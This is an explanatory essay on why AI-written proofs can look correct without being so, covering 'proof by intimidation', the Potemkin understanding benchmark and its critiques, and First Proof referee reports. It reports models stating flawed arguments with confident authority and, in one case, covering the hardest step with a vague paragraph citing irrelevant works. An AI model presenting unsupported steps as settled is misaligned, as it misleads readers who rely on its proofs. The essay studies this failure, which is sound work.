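# Potemkin understanding and proof by intimidation: how AI-written mathematics can look correct without being correct

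## What a proof is, and where the two phrases come from

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write mathematical proofs in the prose of a professional mathematician. Many of these proofs are correct, but others contain a mistake that the prose makes hard to see. Two phrases have become common in discussions of this problem. "Proof by intimidation" is an old mathematicians' joke, and "Potemkin understanding" comes from 2025 research on how to test language models. Both are easier to understand if you know what a proof has to do and who decides whether it has done it.

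### Proofs for readers and proofs for computers

A proof shows, in steps that each follow from what came before, that a statement must be true given things that mathematicians already accept. About a century ago, the German mathematician David Hilbert gave an exact definition, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates. Under this definition, a proof is a list of statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, and the last one is the theorem. Each statement $A_i$ is either an axiom, meaning a starting assumption fixed in advance, or follows from two earlier statements on the list, $A_j$ and "$A_j$ implies $A_i$". Checking such a list takes no judgement, so a patient person who knew no mathematics could do it.

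Almost nobody writes mathematics this way. Nesterov, a doctoral student at Stanford, knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in Hilbert's form. Mathematicians write natural-language proofs, which use ordinary prose and formulas and are judged by a reader. For example, suppose $m$ and $n$ are even. Then $m = 2a$ and $n = 2b$ for some whole numbers $a$ and $b$, so $m + n = 2(a + b)$, which is even. A reader who knows school algebra accepts this at once, filling in the unstated rule that lets one take the 2 outside the bracket and the unstated fact that $a + b$ is a whole number. Research papers leave out far more, because their authors expect readers to have spent years in the same field.

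People decide whether a natural-language proof is good. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* (2026), Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, writes that human proofs have always been social constructs to some extent, since a theorem usually counts as proved once other mathematicians have analysed the argument and found it correct. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Yates that some papers have twenty authors, each of whom understands one part, and nobody understands the whole. Anyone who relies on such a paper is partly trusting other people's judgment that it is correct.

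A formal proof is the nearest practical thing to Hilbert's list. Harrison (2008) defines it as a proof in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so that a purely mechanical process can verify it. The software that verifies it is called a proof assistant, and the most important one for AI-written mathematics is Lean. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, somebody has to fill in what the prose version left out by unpacking the definition of "even", producing the number $a + b$, and justifying the algebra (usually by calling a routine that works it out). If a step fails, Lean reports an error there and does not accept the proof. When every step passes, no doubt remains about the steps, but a person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

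Formal proofs are laborious to write. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*, from June 2025, Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006, calls natural language "very fault-tolerant" and says that one small slip in a formal language turns the whole thing into nonsense. This is a large part of why formal proofs have not replaced informal ones. Most working mathematics is still prose with equations, according to remarks by Tao that OpenAI (2026) summarized in March.

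### Right theorems, wrong proofs

A gap is a step that does not follow from what came before. A proof can have a gap even when the claim it leads to is true, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no two positive whole-number cubes add up to a cube, and likewise for every higher power. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years, almost alone, and presented a proof in lectures at Cambridge in 1993. Newspapers announced that he had solved a 350-year-old problem. Then a reviewer found a serious gap, which meant that the argument did not prove the theorem, and Wiles needed another year to repair the proof.

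Everyone who believed the lectures had therefore accepted a wrong proof of a true theorem. This mistake is a false acceptance, and judging a correct proof wrong is a false rejection. A reader can always make fewer mistakes of one kind by tolerating more of the other. Someone who insists on seeing every omitted step will seldom accept a wrong proof, but will also reject correct ones that leave out only what any specialist knows. A more generous reader will reject fewer correct proofs but accept more wrong ones.

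The crux of a proof is its hardest step, the one on which the rest depends. A competent reader can often fill a gap in a routine calculation in an afternoon, but a gap at the crux may mean that there is no proof at all. Gábor Fejes Tóth found gaps of this kind in Wu-Yi Hsiang's disputed 1993 proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. In a review quoted in Aberdein's *Mathematical wit and mathematical cognition*, he objected that Hsiang would work through what he called the most critical case and then state that the same method gave the general one. Hsiang did this at the places where one expects difficulties, and it was mostly impossible to see how the method would carry over. Thomas Hales later proved the conjecture with heavy use of computers. As Avigad recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, Hales then launched a project, finished in 2014,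 to have a computer check every calculation and every inference.

### A joke about a lecturer

Mathematicians have long told readers that the hard part is easy. Nathaniel Bowditch, who translated Laplace's work on astronomy into English in the early nineteenth century, complained that whenever he came across Laplace's phrase "Thus it plainly appears", he could expect to study for hours or even days before he saw how. Laplace usually had an argument, but the reader had to reconstruct it.

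The phrase "proof by intimidation" came much later. The mathematician Rota (1989), who was a student at Princeton in the early 1950s, says that Mark Kac coined it to describe the lectures of William Feller, one of the founders of modern probability theory. Feller lectured loudly and entertainingly, and when somebody pointed out a glaring mistake he would go red in the face and often shout. He reportedly sometimes asked the objector to leave the classroom. Rota says that Feller's proofs were often deficient but still convincing, and that the main idea was never wrong. The attribution to Kac depends on Rota's memory of events some thirty-five years earlier, and Rota warns the reader to put "It is my opinion that" in front of every sentence.

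Cohen (1961), in *On the Nature of Mathematical Proofs*, applies the phrase "proof by intimidation" to the theorem that every horse has an infinite number of legs. Cohen counts two legs at the back and "fore legs" at the front, which makes six, an odd number of legs for a horse. Horses also have an even number of legs, and infinity is the only number both odd and even, so a horse has infinitely many legs. By 1983 the phrase had a definition of sorts in *Dana Angluin's List of Proof Techniques*, a list of spurious proof methods that still circulates among mathematicians. Its whole entry for proof by intimidation is the word "Trivial."

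Aberdein, a philosopher, explains why the word "trivial" is effective at intimidating people. A student who asks for an explanation of something trivial risks looking like a fool, and so keeps quiet. A famous professor can ask the same simple question without that risk. The word also has no effect on an audience that finds the step trivial too.

Authority can persuade people without any threat of embarrassment. Aberdein cites a 2009 experiment in which Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos showed undergraduates and research mathematicians an informal argument that a run of a million consecutive sevens occurs somewhere in the decimal digits of π. Both groups rated the argument significantly higher when told it was by Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist. One participant reasoned that Gowers would have mentioned any convincing argument to the contrary. That inference is quite sensible, and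 it could influence the ratings because the argument was heuristic. An author's reputation matters much less when every step is written out.

### How the phrase reached AI

The joke became a remark about language models after a meeting in Berkeley, California, which Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* dates to 17 and 18 May 2025. The original account is Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that builds tests for language models, had brought thirty mathematicians together to write questions that they could solve and OpenAI's model o4-mini could not. Each question the model could not solve earned its author $7,500, and the group ended up with ten of them.

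Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, a leader and judge at the meeting, gave the model what he considered a good doctoral-level problem in number theory and watched it reach a correct solution in about ten minutes. The answer ended with a cheeky remark that no citation was necessary because the model had computed the number itself.

The remark about intimidation came from Yang Hui He, a mathematician at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences. There is proof by induction and proof by contradiction, He said, and then there is proof by intimidation: "If you say something with enough authority, people just get scared." In He's view, o4-mini had mastered the technique because it delivered everything with so much confidence. The quotation is easy to misattribute to Ono because Scientific American credits it with "He says" right after a sentence about both Ono and He, so the surname can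 be mistaken for a pronoun. Ono did share the worry that people would trust the model's results too much.

The model need not have been wrong for He's complaint to apply. The boast in Ono's story followed a correct solution, but the problem is that it could also have followed a wrong one.

"Proof by intimidation" lost part of its meaning between its use at Princeton and its use at Berkeley. Feller had rank, a classroom and a temper. Someone reading a chatbot's proof can ask foolish questions without anyone seeing, so Aberdein's account of the embarrassed student does not apply very well. The chatbot case seems closer to the experiment with Gowers's name. The text reads like the work of someone who knows the subject, and the reader gives it the trust that such a person would have earned.

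### The broken signal

Tao has explained why that trust used to be reasonable. "If you were a terrible mathematician, you would also be a terrible mathematical writer," he told Live Science, and you would emphasize the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal." He had made the point more fully the year before on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that a bad proof by a person is quick to spot because it contains really basic mistakes, while a bad proof by a language model can look flawless. The model's errors are often subtle, but once found, they are stupid ones that no human would have made.

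An invented example shows how useful good writing was as a sign of correctness. Suppose that half of a hundred manuscripts are correct, and that nine in ten of the correct ones read well but only one in ten of the wrong ones do. An editor who keeps the manuscripts that read well keeps fifty, of which forty-five are correct. If the wrong ones read well just as often as the correct ones, the editor keeps ninety, of which forty-five are correct, which is no better than picking at random. This loss would occur even if AI were good at mathematics. If ninety-five of the hundred were correct, a well-written manuscript would probably be correct, but the quality of the writing would still not help the editor find the five wrong ones.

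The signal separated amateurs from professionals, but it was never much use for catching the errors of good mathematicians. Nobody could have spotted the flaw in Wiles's 1993 proof from the style. The signal did spare experts from reading hopeless work closely, and without it somebody has to go through the mathematics line by line. Lauren Williams, a mathematician at Harvard, told Nature that AI models can produce something "that looks pretty convincing", and that finding out whether it contains a mistake takes a lot of time. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, says in Vels (2026), in *AI in math*, that journal reviewers used to rely on authors to take responsibility for accuracy and could concentrate on whether a result was interesting. Making sure that a paper contains no errors is a much bigger job, and Portegies is not certain that reviewers will do it.

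### What the writer grasps and what the reader feels

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model correctly answers the questions that would show understanding in a person, but misunderstands the concept in ways that no person would. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades that create an illusion of substance.

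Potemkin understanding concerns the writer, who lacks the grasp of the concept that the answers suggest, while proof by intimidation concerns the reader, who assents for some reason other than the argument. Either can occur without the other. Feller, as Rota describes him, intimidated people but understood the mathematics perfectly well. Conversely, a model might state a definition correctly and then misapply it in a two-line calculation that any student would mark wrong. The model has misunderstood the definition, even though no reader is deceived.

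Potemkin understanding and proof by intimidation also call for different remedies. Checking a formal proof in Lean removes intimidation, because confident prose has no effect on the checker. But a successful check doesn't show whether the author, human or machine, understood the result. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem holds, but it matters a good deal to anyone who plans to rely on the author's next proof without checking it.

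## Potemkin understanding: definition, measurements and objections

Someone who trusts an author's next proof without checking it is making the same kind of inference that teachers make from exams. An exam contains a few dozen of the endless questions one could ask, and a student who answers them well gets credit for the whole subject. In work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues asked why this inference is reasonable for people and whether it also holds for language models. They argue that it is reasonable for people because human misunderstandings are few and predictable. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two good questions expose the mistake.

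### Keystone sets

The formal version starts with $\mathcal{X}$, the set of all strings (pieces of text) that bear on a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that maps a string to 1 if it is valid under that interpretation and to 0 otherwise. The correct interpretation is $f^*$. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of all interpretations a human might hold, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of all those a language model might hold. Every interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_h$ other than $f^*$ is a possible human misunderstanding of the concept.

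A keystone set $S\subseteq\mathcal{X}$ is a minimal set of strings such that if $f\in\mathcal{F}_h$ and $f(x)=f^*(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$, then $f=f^*$. So a person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding when its interpretation $f$ agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ but differs from it on other strings, each of which is called a potemkin.

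The paper's opening example concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then tried to write lines in the scheme but used words that don't rhyme. When the researchers showed it those lines, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme.

To apply the definitions to this example, suppose that people misread ABAB in only one way, as rhyming couplets. The table shows whether each of four strings is valid under each of three interpretations. The stanzas are invented, and only their last words matter.

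| String | Correct, $f^*$ | Person who thinks ABAB means couplets | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lines 1 and 3 rhyme, and lines 2 and 4 rhyme" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stanza ending day, stone, play, alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stanza ending day, play, stone, alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stanza ending day, stone, leaf, cold | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The definition in the top row is a keystone set by itself, because the confused person gets it wrong. The model gets it right and would therefore pass, but it also wrongly offers the last stanza as an example of ABAB, and that stanza is a potemkin.

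The end of the real exchange doesn't fit the formalism. GPT-4o in effect gave the lines a 1 by writing them as an example of ABAB, then a 0 by rejecting them. A function can't give both values to the same input, so strictly speaking the model had no interpretation in the paper's sense. The paper deliberately leaves open how to translate a model's output into a verdict, and it measures this kind of inconsistency separately.

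Their main theoretical result is that keystone questions are a valid test of language models if $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$. This follows immediately from the definition, but the condition is stronger than necessary. It would be enough if every misreading open to models were also open to people ($\mathcal{F}_l\subseteq\mathcal{F}_h$). Even that isn't required, because a misreading that no person would have does no harm if the exam catches it. Whether human tests work for models therefore depends on whether models have such misreadings that pass the exam, which is mostly an empirical question.

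Ordinary benchmark scores also keep some meaning under this result. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from an American high-school AP exam should get about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But we can no longer infer from that score how well the model will do at a different kind of work. Referees make a similar inference when they see that a paper's definitions and routine lemmas are in order and read the rest a little faster.

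### The define-then-use benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues measured how often models pass a keystone and then fail to apply the concept. They collected 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. They used each concept's definition as its keystone. Seven models defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers graded the definitions themselves, accepting 94.2%.

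Each model then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In the classification task, it decided whether an example was a true instance of a concept. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, psychologists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In the generation task, the model produced an instance that met extra constraints. In the editing task, the model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

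The potemkin rate is the proportion of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts that it defined correctly. Across all seven models, the reported rate was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. No model did well on all three tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest generation rate, 0.23, and Qwen2-VL the highest, 0.62.

The rates behind these averages differ widely between subjects. The seven models' average generation rate is roughly 0.71 for game theory, 0.40 for literary techniques and 0.16 for psychological biases. Game theory is the closest of the three to mathematics, and a program graded the answers, so there is the least room for dispute over which ones are right. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven trained to reason at length before answering, was by far the best at classifying game theory examples but still failed 63% of the time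 when it had to construct one.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that fails these tasks might have a wrong but stable idea of the concept, like the person who counts 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it might have no stable idea. Mancoridis and colleagues tried to separate the two by having each of nine models write five true and five false instances of each concept, then judge in a fresh query whether each one was an instance. They call the rate at which a model's judgments disagreed with its own labels incoherence, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as good as guessing. The average was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04.

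A low score on this test doesn't show understanding, because the test can't detect a misconception that a model applies consistently. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always self-consistent, but it did no better than the other models at generating examples and was among the worst at editing them.

The other automated test needs no fixed list of concepts. It uses questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Whenever a model answers one correctly, the model writes five related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. Because a model might approve everything, it also writes a subtly wrong version of each answer and grades that. Every verdict that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The average score was 0.62, where 1 is again the level of guessing.

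The figure of 0.62 is a lower bound because the procedure counts an error only when a model marks its own answer wrong. In that case, the model made a mistake either in answering or in grading. When the model approves a wrong answer, the procedure misses the error, so the true number of errors can only be higher.

In one of their examples, a model correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and the other person's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two people are third cousins. This is correct, since the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people, but the model then rejected its own answer.

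The argument gives a lower bound on errors, but it is less clear that it gives one on potemkins, which are supposed to be misunderstandings that no person would have. A slip in arithmetic or a badly worded question also produces a disagreement. The planted wrong answers, which are half of the total, cause another problem. A model that approved everything would misjudge all the planted answers and score exactly 1. Llama-3.3, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL scored between 0.82 and 0.86, perhaps more because they were lenient graders than because they were confused about the concepts. Leniency is a serious fault in a model that has to judge proofs, but it is different from misunderstanding a concept.

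### Which numbers are doubled

A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is wrong half the time. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore double the error rate on such tasks, so that a score of 1 is what guessing would produce. One critic of the paper found this confusing and halved every figure in the main table to get error rates of 0.28 for classification and 0.20 each for generation and editing.

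The critic was right that the classification rates are scaled, but wrong about the other two columns. The table's caption mentions scaling only for classification, and the detailed results confirm this. In game theory, each model generated one example for each of nine concepts. GPT-4o's rate is 0.78, or seven wrong out of nine. If this figure had been doubled, GPT-4o would have failed on three and a half concepts, which is impossible. Gemini 2.0 has a rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, so it failed on every concept. If 1.00 stood for a failure rate of one half, the standard error could not be zero.

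| Test | Published score | Doubled? | Plain rate of wrong or inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | yes | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | no | 40% |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | yes | 11% |
| Self-grading (lower bound) | 0.62 | yes | 31% |

The published order is therefore misleading, because it makes classification look like the models' weakest skill when it was the strongest of the three. The critic's other complaint, that doubling makes the numbers harder to read, seems fair.

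### Would people do better?

Nobody gave the benchmark's tasks to people who could define the concepts, so there is no human baseline to compare 40% with. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks are not too hard for people, and in an appendix they show failures that someone who understood the concept would not make. They picked those examples for that purpose, so the examples show that such failures exist, but not that most of the 40% are like them.

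Some of the tasks look hard. One game theory prompt asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs, with no number repeated, that has a given number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without making another do worse). A person could understand Pareto optimality and still miscount. For psychological biases, the majority view of three psychologists determined the labels, so a model marked wrong may have agreed with one of the experts. A human baseline would have addressed both concerns.

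Another objection is that people also recite definitions they can't use. Calculus teachers commonly meet students who have memorized the definition of a limit but can't use it to solve problems. This doesn't refute the framework. If such students exist, then $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains interpretations that get the definition right and the applications wrong, so the definition is not a keystone. The objection is more serious for the benchmark, which depends on definitions being keystones. According to the paper, we have faith in anyone who can clearly define a haiku. That is plausible for haikus but less so for a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, a situation in which players choose at random and none can gain by changing their own odds. The paper gives no procedure for showing that a set of questions is a keystone set.

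They consider the possibility that one question is too few, noting that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen the student apply it a few times. So they ran a simulation in which a model got credit only if it defined the concept and also answered some number of classification questions correctly. They then tested it on ten more. Requiring more correct answers beforehand improved its performance only modestly.

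This helps, but ten further questions is a severe standard if the model must get them all right. A model that is right 72.5% of the time, the average on this task, would get ten independent questions right about 4% of the time. Even a model that is right 95% of the time would do so only about 60% of the time. We would expect low scores on this measure from ordinary unreliability, so they are weak evidence about whether the failures differ in kind from human ones.

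The fairest reading of the results is that correct definitions were poor evidence of correct use in the models Mancoridis and colleagues tested. The benchmark relies on the assumption that correct definitions are much better evidence in people.

### Newer models

The benchmark contains no proofs, so its rates don't measure how often AI-written proofs fail. All seven models it tested date from before mid-2025, so the rates may not apply to current models.

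The closest thing to a replication on newer models is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which extends the generate-then-judge test but does not repeat the define-then-use benchmark. Ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced outputs based on 491 concepts and then judged them. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, the reverse of the 2025 scale. Agreement was 0.89 when the model had set out to write a valid example and 0.67 when it had set out to write an invalid one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69. On the 2025 scale the overall scores would be 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22, the same as the earlier figure. The exact match is partly coincidence, since the concepts and models are different, but the result gives no sign that the problem had gone away.

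The gap between valid and invalid examples suggests that models tend to say yes. Such a model will agree with itself about its valid examples and contradict itself about its invalid ones. The paper lists this tendency among the things its method does not yet separate from real inconsistency.

They also found that more consistent models repeated more medical mistakes from a set confirmed by physicians, after allowing for each model's score on a medical exam. The more consistent models were therefore not safer. The pattern appears between models but not within any one model, so it depends on a comparison of only ten, and one of the twelve consistency tests accounts for much of it. It does fit DeepSeek-R1, which was stable and often wrong.

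### The same gap in mathematics

*CORE* (2025), a paper on training models to apply concepts, gives a mathematical counterpart to the rhyme example. GPT-4o correctly stated the rational root theorem but then failed to apply it. Under this theorem, if a polynomial with whole-number coefficients has a root $p/q$ in lowest terms, then $p$ divides the constant term and $q$ divides the leading coefficient. The example comes from a set of exercises that GPT-4o had already failed for conceptual reasons, so it illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

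*Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang et al., October 2026) offers much better evidence. It tests how well seven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can rewrite statements from one branch of mathematics in the language of a neighbouring branch. This is difficult because mathematical terms carry unstated assumptions. A vector space is a collection of things that one can add together and multiply by numbers, where the numbers must form a field, meaning that one can divide by any of them except zero. A module is the same except that its numbers need not allow division, so they might be just the whole numbers. "Vector space" therefore means "module over a field", and anyone who moves a theorem from vector spaces to modules has to state the field condition.

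One of the source statements was "Every vector space admits a basis." A basis is a set of elements from which one can build every element in exactly one way. Claude Opus 5 turned the statement into "Every module admits a basis, i.e. every R-module is free", where R is the system of numbers and "free" means having a basis. This is false for the module over the whole numbers that has only two elements, 0 and 1, with $1+1=0$. Its only candidate for a basis is 1, but 0 can be built as both $0\times 1$ and $2\times 1$, so 1 is not a basis.

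When also told to state every hypothesis that the rewritten statement needed, the same model specified a field, added the axiom of choice (an assumption about infinite sets that the general theorem requires) and pointed out that the result covers more than the finitely generated case. It could produce the right mathematics, but had not done so when asked only to rewrite the statement.

On 45 statements set aside in advance, the models made the claim too broad in 60.6% of rewrites from the specific language to the general one, and never made it too narrow. Going the other way, they made it too narrow in 28.3% of rewrites and too broad in 0.3%. Claude Opus 5 broadened claims least often, at 46.7%, and Claude Sonnet 5 most often, at 73.3%, though differences of this size among seven models could be chance. On 25 theorems from ProofWiki, an online collection written by people, the three models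 tested broadened the claim 93.3% of the time. Language models judged the rewrites, but their judgments agreed closely with a blind expert reading of 60 rewrites, and they caught all 28 of the overly broad statements planted to test them.

The 60.6% is not an error rate, because a broader statement can still be true. In two of the examples, Claude Opus 5 replaced vector-space terms with module terms. One original statement says that a map $P$ with $P^2=P$ splits the space into the part that $P$ sends to zero and the part that $P$ produces, and the rewrite was a correct theorem about modules. The other says that every subspace of a vector space has a complement, a second subspace such that each vector is the sum of one vector from each subspace in exactly one way. That rewrite was false, since the even integers have no complement in the integers. In an earlier run with two models, judges rated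 about 95% or more of the rewrites into general language as true.

The paper concludes from the matching pair that the model was not evaluating what it wrote, but its figures suggest a weaker conclusion. On another set of 45 statements, Claude Opus 5 kept the right level of generality in 6 of the 12 cases where losing that level would make the statement false, and in only 2 of the other 33. So it did respond to truth some of the time. In 21 of those 33 cases, the broader version does no harm, and a mathematician might prefer it.

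When asked to state the hypotheses, Claude Opus 5 wrote the necessary assumption in 33 of 37 rewrites, compared with 8 of 37 without the instruction. It also kept more assumptions that had become redundant when it translated in the other direction, 25 of 37 instead of 19. The paper concludes that the instruction changes how much the model writes without teaching it when a hypothesis is needed. That may be right as a claim about understanding, but the instruction is still useful to someone who wants correct theorems, because a missing assumption can make a theorem false while a redundant one only makes it slightly longer.

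This study also included no proofs, and no people did the same translations. A student new to modules might assume that they all have bases, but it would be strange for a student who could discuss the axiom of choice and the finitely generated case to make that mistake. That combination of knowledge and error matches the definition of potemkin understanding. In proofs, *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) reports that models that can state a theorem correctly may apply it where its hypotheses fail, and *Riemann-Bench* (2026) describes how they may swap the problem's framework for a related one that doesn't apply.

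Models can still prove hard theorems. Wang and colleagues point out that much recent progress has come from generating many candidate solutions and keeping only those that pass an external check. A model that only partly understands a concept can produce a correct proof this way, because the check discards the attempts in which gaps in its understanding led to errors. The danger is greatest where no such check exists, as with Wang and colleagues' translations.

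Some would not call the module case an illusion of understanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws on research into the internal workings of models to argue that many mechanisms, some sound and some crude, run in parallel to produce an output and can reinforce or override one another. In people, the ability to explain something and the ability to use it go together reliably enough that we attribute both to a single understanding. In a model, they may depend on different mechanisms, so a poor performance can hide a sound procedure that was overridden by a worse one.

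This agrees with Mancoridis and colleagues that being able to explain a concept doesn't imply being able to use it, but it gives a different reason for the failure. Queloz and Beckmann also set a demanding standard, requiring that the sound mechanisms be reliably recruited and control the output. Claude Opus 5 would fall short of this standard on the theorem about bases, because it could evidently supply the missing condition but did so only after being asked.

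## How a wrong proof hides its error

Claude Opus 5's false theorem about bases was a single sentence, and anyone who knows modules would catch it. The same kind of omission is harder to see inside a proof, where correct steps surround it. Readers also slow down where something looks difficult, hurry through routine algebra and usually take a cited theorem on trust, so they are most likely to miss an error in a step that looks routine or relies on a citation.

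### A false proof of a true theorem

Here is an invented proof of a well-known exercise in analysis, short enough to check in full. Let $f$ be a continuous function on the positive numbers, so its graph has no jumps. Suppose that for every fixed $x>0$, the values $f(x), f(2x), f(3x), \ldots$ tend to 0. The claim is that $f(y)$ tends to 0 as $y$ grows through all the real numbers, not only along evenly spaced points.

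> Let $\varepsilon>0$. For each $x$ in $[1,2]$ there is a whole number $N(x)$ such that $|f(nx)|<\varepsilon$ for all $n\ge N(x)$. By compactness of $[1,2]$, let $N$ be the maximum of $N(x)$. Take any $y\ge N$, and let $n$ be the largest whole number not exceeding $y$. Then $x=y/n$ lies in $[1,2]$ and $n\ge N\ge N(x)$, so $|f(y)|=|f(nx)|<\varepsilon$.

Every sentence is right except the one about compactness. A finite list of numbers has a largest one, but $[1,2]$ contains infinitely many points, and $N(x)$ could be 10 at one point, 1,000 at another, and so on without limit. Compactness means that whenever open intervals cover $[1,2]$, finitely many of them already cover it. To use it here, the proof would need an open interval around each $x$ on which the same $N(x)$ works. For each $n$, continuity gives an interval that works for that $n$, but the proof needs a single interval that works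 for every $n$ from $N(x)$ onwards, and these intervals may shrink to nothing as $n$ grows.

The functions $g_n(x)=x^n(1-x^n)$ on $[0,1]$ show that this can happen. At $x=1$ they all equal 0, and for smaller $x$ the factor $x^n$ tends to 0, so $g_n(x)$ tends to 0 at every point. The functions are continuous and the interval is compact, so if the sentence about compactness were valid, every $g_n$ from some $n$ onwards would stay below $\varepsilon$ on the whole interval. But the maximum of $g_n$ is always 1/4, which it reaches where $x^n=1/2$. This peak is at $x=0.5$ for $n=1$, at about 0.933 for $n=10$ and at about 0.993 for $n=100$, and it eventually passes every point below 1.

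Convergence is pointwise when the values tend to 0 at each point separately, and uniform when a single $N$ works for all points. The fluent proof treats pointwise convergence as uniform. This is like inferring from "every lock has a key" that one key opens every lock.

The claim about $f$ is still true, and the Baire category theorem repairs the proof. The theorem implies that if a sequence of closed sets $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ covers $[1,2]$, then at least one of them contains an interval. Let $E_N$ be the set of $x$ in $[1,2]$ for which $|f(nx)|\le\varepsilon$ for all $n\ge N$. Each $E_N$ is closed because $f$ is continuous, and every $x$ belongs to some $E_N$. So some $E_N$ contains an interval $[a,b]$ with $a<b$, which means that $|f|\le\varepsilon$ on $[na,nb]$ for every $n\ge N$. These intervals get longer as $n$ grows, and once $n\ge a/(b-a)$ each one reaches the start of the next. Together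 they cover all large $y$, so $|f(y)|\le\varepsilon$ for all large $y$.

The bad sentence is easy to miss because it resembles a famous theorem, that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. It also uses words associated with that theorem, such as "continuous", "maximum" and "compactness". But the theorem applies to $N(x)$ only if $N(x)$ is continuous, and nothing suggests that it is.

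Looking for a counterexample wouldn't help either, because the sentence's conclusion is true. If $f(y)$ tends to 0, then a single $N$ works for every $x$ in $[1,2]$. Conversely, the rest of the proof gets from that $N$ to the theorem in two lines. The bad sentence's conclusion is therefore equivalent to the theorem, and the only argument given for it is "by compactness".

A reader can still tell that a proof is wrong without finding the error. The fluent proof never uses the continuity of $f$, and without continuity the claim is false. Let $f$ equal 1 at the square root of each prime number and 0 everywhere else. The ratio of two different such roots is irrational, so the multiples of a given $x$ include at most one of them, and $f(nx)$ tends to 0 for every $x$. But there are infinitely many primes, so $f(y)$ does not tend to 0. The fluent proof would apply to this function too, so it must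 contain an error.

Mathematicians used the same kind of test on real AI proofs in First Proof, a project that sets AI systems research problems whose solutions the setters have not published. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents the first batch, from February 2026. Nikhil Srivastava asked about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. The only attempt at the general case, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, never used the fact that the operation involved preserves real roots. Srivastava knew it couldn't succeed without that fact, because the inequality fails for polynomials with non-real roots. Similarly, Shmuel Weinberger rejected a family of topology proofs because they used only two general properties of a space, and a known example has both properties but violates the conclusion.

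### Careful everywhere except the crux

In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), expert referees judged the solutions without knowing which system wrote them. In their June reports, the referees repeatedly noted that the AI solutions worked out routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the most difficult steps. By October, the best system solved nine of ten new problems, according to First Proof (2026). The June cases remain useful because the referees described in detail how each proof went wrong. The label 8C, for example, means problem 8 as answered by system C, which was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

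Problem 8 came from the theory of matroids, which abstract the idea of independent vectors. In ordinary geometry, replacing every subspace with its perpendicular complement reverses inclusions, so if a line lies in a plane, the plane's complement lies in the line's complement. The problem starts with such a reversal on a small family of spaces and asks whether it extends to a much larger family. Before the test, the problem's contributors predicted that an AI system would find it easier to guess the answer and construct the extended map than to verify that the map sends every space in the family to a space in the same family.

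The referees found 8C generally clear and readable. It covered easy material at length but gave the most crucial step one vague paragraph, which claimed that the result followed by standard arguments and cited several important works. The referees judged that standard arguments were not enough and that the cited works were irrelevant to the claim.

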